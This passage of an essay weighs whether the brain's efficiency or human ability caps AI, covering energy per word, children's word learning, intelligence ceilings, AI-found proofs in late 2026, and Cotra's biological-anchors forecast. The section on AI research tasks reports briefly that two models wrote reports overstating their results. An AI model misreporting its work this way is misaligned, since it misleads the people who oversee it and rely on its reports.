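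Some physicists have given similar opinions. Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020). David Wolpert expects the machinery that sends one bit along a neuron's output fiber to be very far from the theoretical best (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020).

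*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) concludes the opposite, that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the minimum energy. This figure assumes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, each erasing 128 bits. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same method would give nearly 8,000 times the minimum.

Jacob Cannell made a more careful case in 2022 that the brain is close to as energy-efficient as possible for the work it does. He argued that a bit has to carry about 50 times the Landauer energy to be reliable. He also thought that a synapse does something like multiplying two numbers at eight-bit precision, and that doing this with analog signals takes about 6,000 electronvolts. He argued too that for every bit a wire carries, it must lose energy in proportion to its length.

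The main reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by a writer called DaemonicSigil, takes up each of these points:

- A reliable bit may need a lot of energy to store, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit.
- Nothing in physics requires analog multiplication. The minimum for multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts.
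- Moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for free.

Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which don't recover this energy, and that the alternatives might never be practical. He accepted that he should have said so more consistently.

The two sides may disagree less about the numbers than it seems. Cannell's 6,000 electronvolts is over 300,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit, close to Yudkowsky's factor of half a million. They disagree about whether a machine could avoid using that energy.

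Cannell's claim about the minimum energy wires need held up poorly even for conventional technology. He helped fund a prize for checking his work, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes the results. One winner, spxtr, calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable 100 meters long loses about 0.06 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimeter, while Cannell's supposed minimum was about 10. That cable is about two centimeters thick, too thick to use in a chip or a brain, so Cannell could still be right about tiny wires in practice. Another winner, Steven Byrnes, rejected the physical model behind the claim, in which a wire copies each bit from one nanometer-sized tile to the next. The organizer had given a talk on Cannell's views but ended up "much more skeptical" of them.

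The reply to Cannell is right about the physics. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) even finds that one class of network could compute its answers without using energy if it worked slowly enough, and would need energy only for its memory. That leaves Cannell's argument as a forecast that engineers will struggle to beat the brain's energy per operation with familiar kinds of hardware. Even if he is right, a machine that needs fewer operations could use less energy overall than the brain.

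Current chips may or may not use more energy per operation than the brain. A data center of Nvidia H100 chips performs about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Carlsmith's range for the brain works out to between 5 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, so the chips could be anywhere from nearly three times as efficient as the brain to almost 4,000 times less efficient.

### Energy per word and per problem

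It is fairer to compare the energy a brain and an AI system use for the same task than to compare running one with training the other. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) repeats the common view that the brain is orders of magnitude more efficient than AI, but it contrasts the 20 watts a brain runs on with the energy of large training runs.

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy that the brain and language models use per word. A brain that runs on 20 watts while a person speaks 200 words a minute uses 6 joules per word. In public measurements, 12 language models running on Nvidia chips used distinctly less.

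Later measurements allow a comparison for whole tasks. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that models used an average of 4,625 joules per response to a problem-solving task, about 25 times as much as for a reply in ordinary conversation. A brain uses 4,625 joules in just under four minutes. If both solve the problem correctly, a person who takes longer than that uses more energy than the model. A chat reply takes about 185 joules, roughly what a person's brain uses while they say 30 words. The model figures cover only the chips, leaving out cooling and training, and the human figures cover only the brain, though the whole body uses about 100 watts.

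The models' advantage depends on batching, which means serving many users at once. The chip has to load the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, but one load can serve every user in the batch. Suppose loading takes 1 joule and each user's own calculations take 0.02 joules. Each token then takes 1.02 joules with one user, but only 0.03 joules with 100 users. A robot working alone in a forest couldn't share the loading energy this way.

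A brain stores its memories where it uses them, so it doesn't need batching. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest of 170 AI chips and systems he surveyed held 288 gigabytes, at least 200 times less.

The brain also takes far less energy to train than large AI models do. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a person's whole body uses about as much energy in 25 years as training a model with 10 billion parameters. That is about 22 megawatt-hours. A training run that draws 300 megawatts for three months uses about 650,000 megawatt-hours, as much as the bodies of about 30,000 people use from birth to age 25.

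However, developers only have to train a model once. As Moravec noted in 1998, each customer's copy of a program is "born" fully educated, whereas every child has to start again. If copies of the model do the work of more than 30,000 people, training the model takes less energy per worker than teaching humans does.

### How many words does a child need?

The brain's lead is clearest in how little data it needs to learn. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child receives 100,000 to a million words a month, and no more than 30 or 40 million by age three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a figure of about 100 million by age 13. The average college-aged person has encountered about 350 million words, according to an estimate in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*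 (2026). Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11.5 trillion words, which is more than 30,000 times the college-aged person's total.

Part of this gap is misleading. Llama 3's training text covered far more subjects than any student studies, and the model might have needed much less text to learn English alone. Yet when Frank trained small language models on 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard, the models learned differently from children. He also studied reports from the parents of 1,841 children who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his statistical model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If every new sentence taught a child as much as the last, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. The best fits were between 10.6 and 13.3,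 so doubling the age multiplies the odds by at least 1,500. For the language models, with amount of text in place of age, κ was about 1.

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can pick up "ibex" on one trip to the zoo. Frank suggests that children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and that they use the words they know to work out new ones. But the parents reported what their children said, so some of the acceleration may come from the children getting better at talking.

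Children also see and touch what people are talking about. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more data, but they did worse on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificial text. This suggests that children learn some of what they know about meaning and the world from sources other than the words they hear. But children who are born blind also learn to talk fluently, so sight can't explain the whole gap between children and models.

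Engineers have begun to reduce the gap. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. With 200 million tokens, the best method did as well as the standard one would with five times as much text. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a billion-parameter model trained for $1,500 on 40 billion different tokens, 100 to 900 times fewer than usual. It performed about as well as open models with two to seven billion parameters. However, these are small models, and HRM-Text still used nearly 90 times as many words as a student has encountered. The result also depends on which text the developers chose, since a model can learn more from a good textbook than from most web pages. But because the gap shrank this much when engineers worked on it, it seems to reflect their priorities more than a law of nature.

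### Did evolution do some of the learning in advance?

A common reply is that the comparison is unfair, because a model starts with random parameters while a baby's brain reflects hundreds of millions of years of selection. If we counted everything the baby's ancestors experienced, people might look like slow learners.

But a baby can inherit very little of that experience. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold about 80,000 to 800,000 times as much information as the genome's 750 megabytes, which supports Patel's point that genes can't specify every connection. Moravec compared the newborn brain to a block of marble that learning carves into a sculpture.

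A small amount of inherited information could still save a great deal of learning. Suppose you have to draw a curve after seeing a few points on it. Three points are enough if you are told it is a circle, but without that one-word hint you need points all the way round. Genes could similarly give a baby an interest in faces and voices, or a good rule for changing its synapses, without containing any facts about the world.

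This reply therefore explains some of the brain's lead, but it doesn't show that machines can't catch up. If a better way of learning fits into 750 megabytes along with instructions for building the rest of the body, engineers could put it in a machine once they found it, though the search could be long.

### Is the lead in data a limit?

The brain does not seem to set the minimum energy or computation needed to run intelligence, at least for language. Models use less energy per word than people do, and probably less computation, although no model yet does everything a brain does. The brain still learns far more efficiently than models do, most clearly in how little data it needs, and no one has shown that a machine can overcome this lead.

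Still, there are good reasons to doubt that people learn from as little data as possible. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so natural selection has had little time to make brains good at learning from text. A learner must encounter a word at least once to know that it exists, but a student who knows 40,000 words has encountered nearly 9,000 words of language for each one, mostly common words repeated many times. A well-chosen course of reading could be much shorter, for a person or a machine.

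Developers have also had little reason to make models learn from less text while they could download more. Olin-Ammentorp notes that new sources of training data are becoming scarce. If the gap stays as wide after developers can no longer get more text, that will be much better evidence of a limit than its present size.

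## Is human ability a ceiling?

If human ability is a ceiling, a general AI could match the best human thinkers but not surpass them, however much energy, data or computing power it had.

### Why would evolution have stopped at the limit?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that we are probably the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilization. Natural selection takes a very long time to change a brain much, while people went from the first farms to computers in about 12,000 years. A lineage that slowly becomes more intelligent will therefore start a civilization soon after it is able to, before selection can make it much more intelligent. Humans were the first to reach that point, which doesn't require intelligence anywhere near the maximum possible.

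The timing doesn't fit Bostrom's account perfectly. People have had brains about as large as ours for most of the last 300,000 years, but have farmed for only about the last 12,000. If greater intelligence was still an advantage, selection had a long time to produce it. The climate of the last ice age may have made farming impractical, which would make the delay consistent with Bostrom's account. Or the drawbacks of a cleverer brain may have come to outweigh its benefits for hunter-gatherers.

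Most of the drawbacks of a larger brain, such as the extra food and the harder births, come from being an animal. The neuroscientist Michel Hofman argues that wiring is a limit too. If every neuron connected to every other, doubling the number of neurons would roughly quadruple the number of connections. Real brains avoid this by keeping most connections short, but wiring still takes up a growing share of a larger brain, and signals take longer to cross it. Past a certain size, growth would bring no benefit.

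Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 meters per second. If a signal has to travel between two parts of a mind and back within a hundredth of a second, the parts can be at most 60 centimeters apart. If signals traveled at the speed of light, the parts could be up to 1,500 kilometers apart.

There are also trade-offs between abilities. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig, in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), point out that stimulants that help people with poor attention can make others perform worse. Someone who concentrates hard may miss what is going on around her. A computer program can have the same problem, but its owner can run one copy that concentrates and another that keeps watch.

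None of these limits applies to a machine that fills a warehouse and takes its power from the grid. Even human brains probably have some room to improve. Suppose an ability depends on 10,000 places in the genome, and half of all people have the helpful version at each one. The average person then has 5,000 helpful versions. The standard deviation is only 50, so the highest count among eight billion people is about 5,300. The benefits would surely stop adding up long before 10,000, but it would be odd if nobody could be cleverer than the cleverest person so far.

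### Universal explainers

Deutsch thinks engineers must understand intelligence before they can build it, and that the result could never differ from human intelligence in kind. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. He concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalize. He rejects the worry that people might one day be to machines as insects are to people.

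The premise about computers is sound. With enough paper and time, a person can carry out the steps of any program. But she can do that without understanding what the program is doing, so she might work out an excellent chess move without knowing why it is good. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second. At one position a minute, a person would need about 380 years to work through one second of its search.

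Deutsch's argument therefore also depends on the ability to understand explanations being all or nothing, so that a mind which has it at all can understand any explanation. There is some support for this in physics, since people have come to understand quantum theory with brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers. But an explanation might have too many parts for a person to hold in mind at once. Written notes help if each part makes sense on its own, but nobody has shown that every true explanation can be divided this way.

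Even if Deutsch is right, people could fall far behind machines. A machine that thought a million times faster than we do would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds. To keep up, people would have to speed up their own thinking with the same technology, as Deutsch expects them to. His view limits which ideas a machine could have that we couldn't, but a machine could still beat an unaided person at every task with a deadline.

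### Is human intelligence general at all?

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public disagreement in December 2025 between two leading AI researchers over whether people have general intelligence. LeCun said on a podcast that people think of themselves as general but are highly specialized. For example, he said "we suck" at chess because we don't have the speed or memory to search through many lines of play.

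Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in the kinds of problems it faces. But he thinks brains and current AI models are approximate Turing machines, which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people could invent chess, let alone the 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

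LeCun is right if "general" means able to do every possible task. A rule that turns 53 yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer can take up to 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) bits to specify. On Olin-Ammentorp's higher estimate, the brain's synapses hold about 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, so nearly all of these rules are too large for a brain to store. With 300 inputs, nearly all are too large for any computer that people could ever build. But almost all of these rules are arbitrary lists of answers that nobody would want to learn, so being unable to learn them is not a great weakness.

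Neither man's position supports an ability ceiling. If people are specialists, as LeCun holds, machines have plenty of room to beat them outside their specialty. In a later paper, LeCun and his co-authors argue that evolution specialized us and that we can't see our own blind spots, so human-level generality is the wrong goal for AI (covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*). If Hassabis is right, people and machines can learn the same things in principle, and what they learn in practice depends on how much time, memory and data they have. LeCun did call it "complete delusion" to expect AGI in a year or two, but he was judging language models, which he thinks are the wrong method.

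### Does extra intelligence buy less and less?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives reasons to doubt that machines which improve themselves will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One is that good ideas get harder to find as research proceeds, just as fish in a pond get harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Chipmakers doubled the capacity of their chips every two years between 1971 and 2014, but their research became 18 times less productive, so they needed far more money and staff to keep up that pace.

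Thorstad's 2022 working paper of the same name adds that one slow component can hold back a whole system. If a fraction *f* of a program's running time becomes *s* times faster, the program as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

When *f* is nine-tenths, this cannot exceed 10, however large *s* gets. Thorstad also warns against extending a curve too far. In a well-known model from 1960, the world's population becomes infinite in 2026.

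These are good reasons to expect any explosive growth to slow down, but they don't imply that it will stop at human level. Suppose each 10 percent gain in ability takes twice as much research as the one before. A thousand times the effort that went into the first gain would produce about ten gains, which would multiply ability by 2.6. A system that started at human level would end up well above it, though far short of a singularity. Thorstad disputes the speed of growth, and grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence.

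Some tasks have a ceiling that no amount of intelligence can raise. A careful child can always avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, for example. In weather forecasting, small measurement errors keep growing. If they double every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead takes measurements about 1,000 times as precise, and intelligence alone can't provide that precision. People may be close to the limit on some of these tasks. Chess players once suspected the same of their own game, but computers have since shown that even the best of them were far from perfect.

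### Can a model surpass the people it learned from?

In pre-training, a language model gets the lowest loss by predicting what people would write, including their mistakes. Many people concluded that such a model could approach human ability but never exceed it.

Human ability may not be a ceiling even for a model trained only to imitate people. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. A model that gives the most common answer can therefore beat everyone it learned from, though not where they all make the same mistake. Yudkowsky has also pointed out that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes, then write the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model would have to factor the product, which is much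 harder than multiplying. Being able to do so would lower the model's loss, although training may never produce that ability.

Reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check avoids the problem more directly, because it never compares the model with a person. A program runs the model's code or verifies each step of its proof, training makes the choices that led to success more likely, and the improved model tries harder problems. The program only has to recognize a solution, not find one. If a model succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one success to learn from in that many tries. As it improves, it can start learning from problems that it used to solve only once in a million attempts. But a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, so what it learned from people still affects which problems it can start with. In Go,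 learning from people turned out to be unnecessary. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself, then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

The method works only as well as the results can be checked. If people have to grade the work, a model can improve until they can no longer tell better from worse. That limit is higher than what they could produce themselves, since a reader can recognize a better novel than she could write, but it may not be much higher.

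### What AI proved in late 2026

Mathematics suits this kind of training because a computer can check proofs written in a language such as Lean. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes below *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √*x*. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof contains 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written.

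The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the one number theorists meant, and ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been proved never to accept a false proof.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude both contributed. Alpöge had a plan for combining two very different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the right real case. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

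Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For an *n* × *n* grid, a computer can find the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a power of *n*. The new theorem rules this out for the permanent. In Anthropic's version, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

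exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c*,

which eventually overtakes every power of *n*. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the exact answer is still a long way off.

Doubling the size of two matrices multiplies the work of multiplying them by 8 with the schoolbook method and by 7 with Strassen's. On November 24, OpenAI proved that the best possible factor is 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. Many experts had been extremely confident that it was 4. In a post titled *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson wrote that he had never expected a proof of anything above 4 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

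OpenAI then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, in six papers dated December 4. According to the conjecture, any four-dimensional space that can be matched to a sphere continuously can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases. OpenAI constructed a space that can be matched continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) notes that the Lean proof covers a single counterexample, while OpenAI argues in the papers that there are infinitely many.

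### Where AI still falls short

In the same month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index. This test gives AI systems freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best score when the test appeared in October 2025 was 2.5 percent. Progress has been rapid, but Fable 5.2 still did worse than the professional on most projects.

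Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a harder kind of task, in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results.

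This was one method, and Epoch chose it because it had worked. Many human researchers given the same assignment would also have failed. But an AI that was generally more capable than the best people should have done much better than 15 percent.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This fits how reinforcement learning works and most of these results. Epoch's test fits less well, because anyone can measure whether a training method works. The difference from mathematics may be that each measurement takes an expensive experiment, whereas Lean can check a step of a proof at almost no cost. If so, the cost of a check matters as well as whether one exists.

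Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Williams raises the possibility that this skill won't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that models will keep struggling to plan a wedding. The jump from 2.5 to 41.3 percent on freelance projects counts against a strong version of Williams's possibility, since few of those projects come with an automatic checker. The comparison between fields also slightly understates what AI can do, because Zhang (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP with an internal research model, while Fable 5.2 is a public one.

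### Beyond any person, or beyond everyone together?

AI has now gone beyond any person in parts of mathematics, proving theorems that nobody had managed to prove. Two companies proved VP ≠ VNP within about four hours of each other, so it wasn't a single lucky run. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks AI has overtaken people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Anyone who still believes human ability is a ceiling has to make an exception for research mathematics, as they already had to for arithmetic and chess.

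The freelance projects are harder to interpret because they come from many trades, and no one person is a professional animator, architect and programmer. One person attempting all of them might well score below 41.3 percent. So a model can have a wider range of skills than any individual and still be worse than the specialist at most of the work. General AI, as usually defined, has to match people on each task, and a system beyond any person would also have to beat the specialists.

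Humanity working together is a much higher standard than individual ability, since no single person could design and build an airliner. Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years. Tom Gur of Cambridge, whom Zhang quotes, said the VP ≠ VNP work went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

But this shows that AI has done more than mathematicians had done, and they may have been capable of more. Mathematicians choose their own problems, and most avoid one that everyone else has failed to solve. Claude also had a human partner and learned from published mathematics. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written his own draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more than 900 pages long, without AI. He says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, one person could have proved the theorem without AI.

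The neuroscientist Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares Claude's advance to Deep Blue's search, only wide as well as deep. He used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29 percent of the links between its steps crossed from one field to another. These numbers are rough, because Zador isn't a mathematician and his program sorted the steps largely by the names of files and results. He says that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Alpöge does call one of its ideas "new and shocking", but a new idea can come from within existing fields. A large team of specialists could in principle cover 12 fields, but they would have had to know which 12 to bring together.

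### Beyond human understanding?

When the Riemann proof appeared, nobody understood it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge had said that a written version would run to over 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000.

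The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share a proof and learn from it, and that the AI proofs have failed at this. This is a fair complaint about the proofs' value to mathematicians. It is weaker evidence that humans can't understand the ideas, because mathematicians had only just begun to study them, and Alpöge suspects that most of the proofs' length is unnecessary.

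Length alone wouldn't put a proof beyond human understanding either. One mathematician reading ten pages a day would need more than 16 years to get through 60,000 pages, but 100 mathematicians could divide them up and finish in two months. Deutsch thinks people can overcome limits of this kind. A proof would be beyond human understanding in his sense only if people couldn't break it into parts they could follow, even with unlimited time and help from machines. Nobody has produced such a proof, and it would be hard to recognize one because someone might still find a simpler version.

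One of the first simplifications, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), appeared twelve days after Alpöge's announcement. It gives a short derivation based on other mathematicians' work on the Lean proof. One estimate is left unproved, and it isn't yet clear how much of the difficulty lies in that estimate.

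## How have forecasts based on biology fared, and what can evolution add to one made now?

Since the 1980s, several forecasters have estimated how much computation a brain does, or how much evolution did, to predict when computers could match it. Their earliest predicted dates have passed, and enough has happened since 2020 to check most of the assumptions behind the best-known recent forecast.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

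In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He extrapolated the trend in computer speeds to predict that supercomputers would match this by about 2010, and he expected human-level AI at around the same time. The hardware arrived sooner than he predicted, with Japan's Earth Simulator exceeding 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second in 2002. But human-level AI still hadn't arrived by 2020, when the fastest supercomputer was more than 10,000 times as fast as Moravec thought necessary.

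Moravec estimated the computing speed needed to run a mind, and he assumed that engineers with a fast enough machine would soon find the right program. Today's developers find the program by training, which takes far more computation than running it. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take a machine with the speed he estimated about 1,000 years.

Kurzweil started from a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he calculated in 2001 that in 2023 $1,000 would buy the equivalent of one brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that in 2049 it would buy ten billion times as much. A leading home graphics card of 2023, Nvidia's RTX 4090, cost about $1,600 and did roughly 8 × 10¹³ standard FLOP per second. Per dollar, that is nearly 400 times less than he expected. Yet chatbots could already hold a fluent conversation by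 2023, and his best-known date, 2029 for a machine that passes a demanding Turing test, could still be right.

So Moravec was right about hardware but wrong about AI, and Kurzweil may be roughly right about AI despite having been wrong about hardware. Their records are poor evidence that the year a machine matches the brain's speed is closely linked to the year it matches the brain's abilities.

People have also used evolution to argue for late dates. Yudkowsky recalls that in about 2006 someone calculated that all the brains in our evolutionary past had done some 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that general AI wasn't coming any time soon. This argument assumes engineers will need as much computation as evolution used, when at best that amount would be enough.

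### How Cotra's model works

Cotra included the computation for training a mind as well as for running it. Her 2020 model forecasts transformative AI, with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's, by asking when somebody will be able to afford the necessary training run. Her main way of estimating the size of that run has four steps:

1. Take 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain and multiply by ten, because engineers' designs will probably be somewhat less efficient.
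2. Estimate how many parameters a network of that size would have. The networks of 2020 suggested about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
3. Estimate how many examples it takes to train that many parameters. Extrapolating from existing models gives about 10¹³.
4. Decide how many seconds of activity, *H*, make up one example. This is the "horizon", the time a model has to act before it learns whether it did well.

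Multiplying these gives

10¹⁶ FLOP per second × *H* seconds × 10¹³ examples = *H* × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Cotra's own central figure is about ten times higher, at *H* × 10³⁰.

Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon. A model that predicts the next word learns almost at once whether it was right, while one that runs a company might wait years. Cotra thought customer service would have a short horizon, because a good reply depends mostly on what the customer has just said. But natural selection may have tested some abilities, such as picking up new skills quickly, only over whole lifetimes. If a model has to acquire them in the same way, each training example could last months or years. Even the estimates that start from the brain therefore depend on assumptions about evolution.

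She gave separate weights to short, medium and long horizons, and to three other anchors:

| Anchor | Assumption | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computation a brain does by age 32 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Each example lasts up to 17 minutes | 10³⁰ to 10³³ | 20% |
| Genome | The network needs only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
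| Medium horizon | Each example lasts from 17 minutes to 12 days | 10³³ to 10³⁶ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Each example lasts from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have done | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

As Epoch AI explains, the remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

Cotra chose the weights by judgment. She doubted the lifetime anchor partly because it implied that companies could already have trained transformative AI for a modest sum, and none had. She also doubted it because models needed much more experience than people. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes.

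Her evidence against the genome anchor came from mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. If genome size in bytes were the right guide, somebody could have trained a mouse-sized network in 2020, for about $2 million, to pick up unfamiliar video games within minutes. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way but hadn't succeeded.

### From computation to a date

The model's other main inputs, given in *Biological Anchors*, are the price of computation, progress in algorithms, and spending. In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra assumed that this price would halve every 2.5 years, and that the computation required would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 percent of a large country's GDP.

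We can do a rough version by hand. In 2025, a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a $1 billion training run would use 4 × 10²⁶. That was a good guess, since training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. Algorithms would be about four times as efficient as in 2020, so the run would match one that used 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This figure, physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, is called effective compute.

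After 2025, the three trends multiply to growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose the requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, in the middle of the medium-horizon range. The time needed is then

log(3 × 10³⁴ / 1.6 × 10²⁷) / log(2.5) ≈ 18 years,

which gives a date of about 2043. Cotra's full calculation gave a later median of 2052, partly because she assumed that progress would eventually level off and that no anchor might be enough. It also gave a 10 percent chance by 2031 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Cotra, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, describes her bottom line in 2020 as a median of about 2050, with roughly a 15 percent chance by 2036. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

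The strange anchors matter less than one might expect because the forecast date depends on the logarithm of the compute requirement. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only two and a half years. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds. If effective compute grew tenfold a year instead, the 18 years in the example would shrink to seven. Scott Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that keeping only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates.

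A forecasting tournament in 2022 showed how much these forecasts depend on assumptions about growth. The participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaces Cotra's predictions about hardware costs, spending and algorithms with theirs, but keeps her estimate of the computation required. This moves the median to about 2090. Two sets of reasonable-looking growth figures therefore gave dates 40 years apart from the same biological estimate, and the superforecasters' figures moved the date in the wrong direction.

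### What happened to the growth rates

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a revised model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median to 2043. Two years later, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox compared the model's inputs with what had happened since 2020. He found that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, rather than the roughly 30 percent more efficient that the forecasters had expected. On a logarithmic scale, underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth in effective compute.

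The exact rates depend on the years and models counted. In Crox's own comparison with Davidson's model, expected growth was about 2.5-fold and observed growth was 12-fold, so the gap may be even larger than Alexander's figures suggest.

Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on a study of image recognition. The study found that the computation needed to match a network called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody could yet measure progress towards it, whereas researchers could aim directly at a narrow, well-defined test like image recognition. Her reasoning was sensible, but she should have assumed faster progress, because later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where the easy gains are still available. Cotra had warned that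 she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

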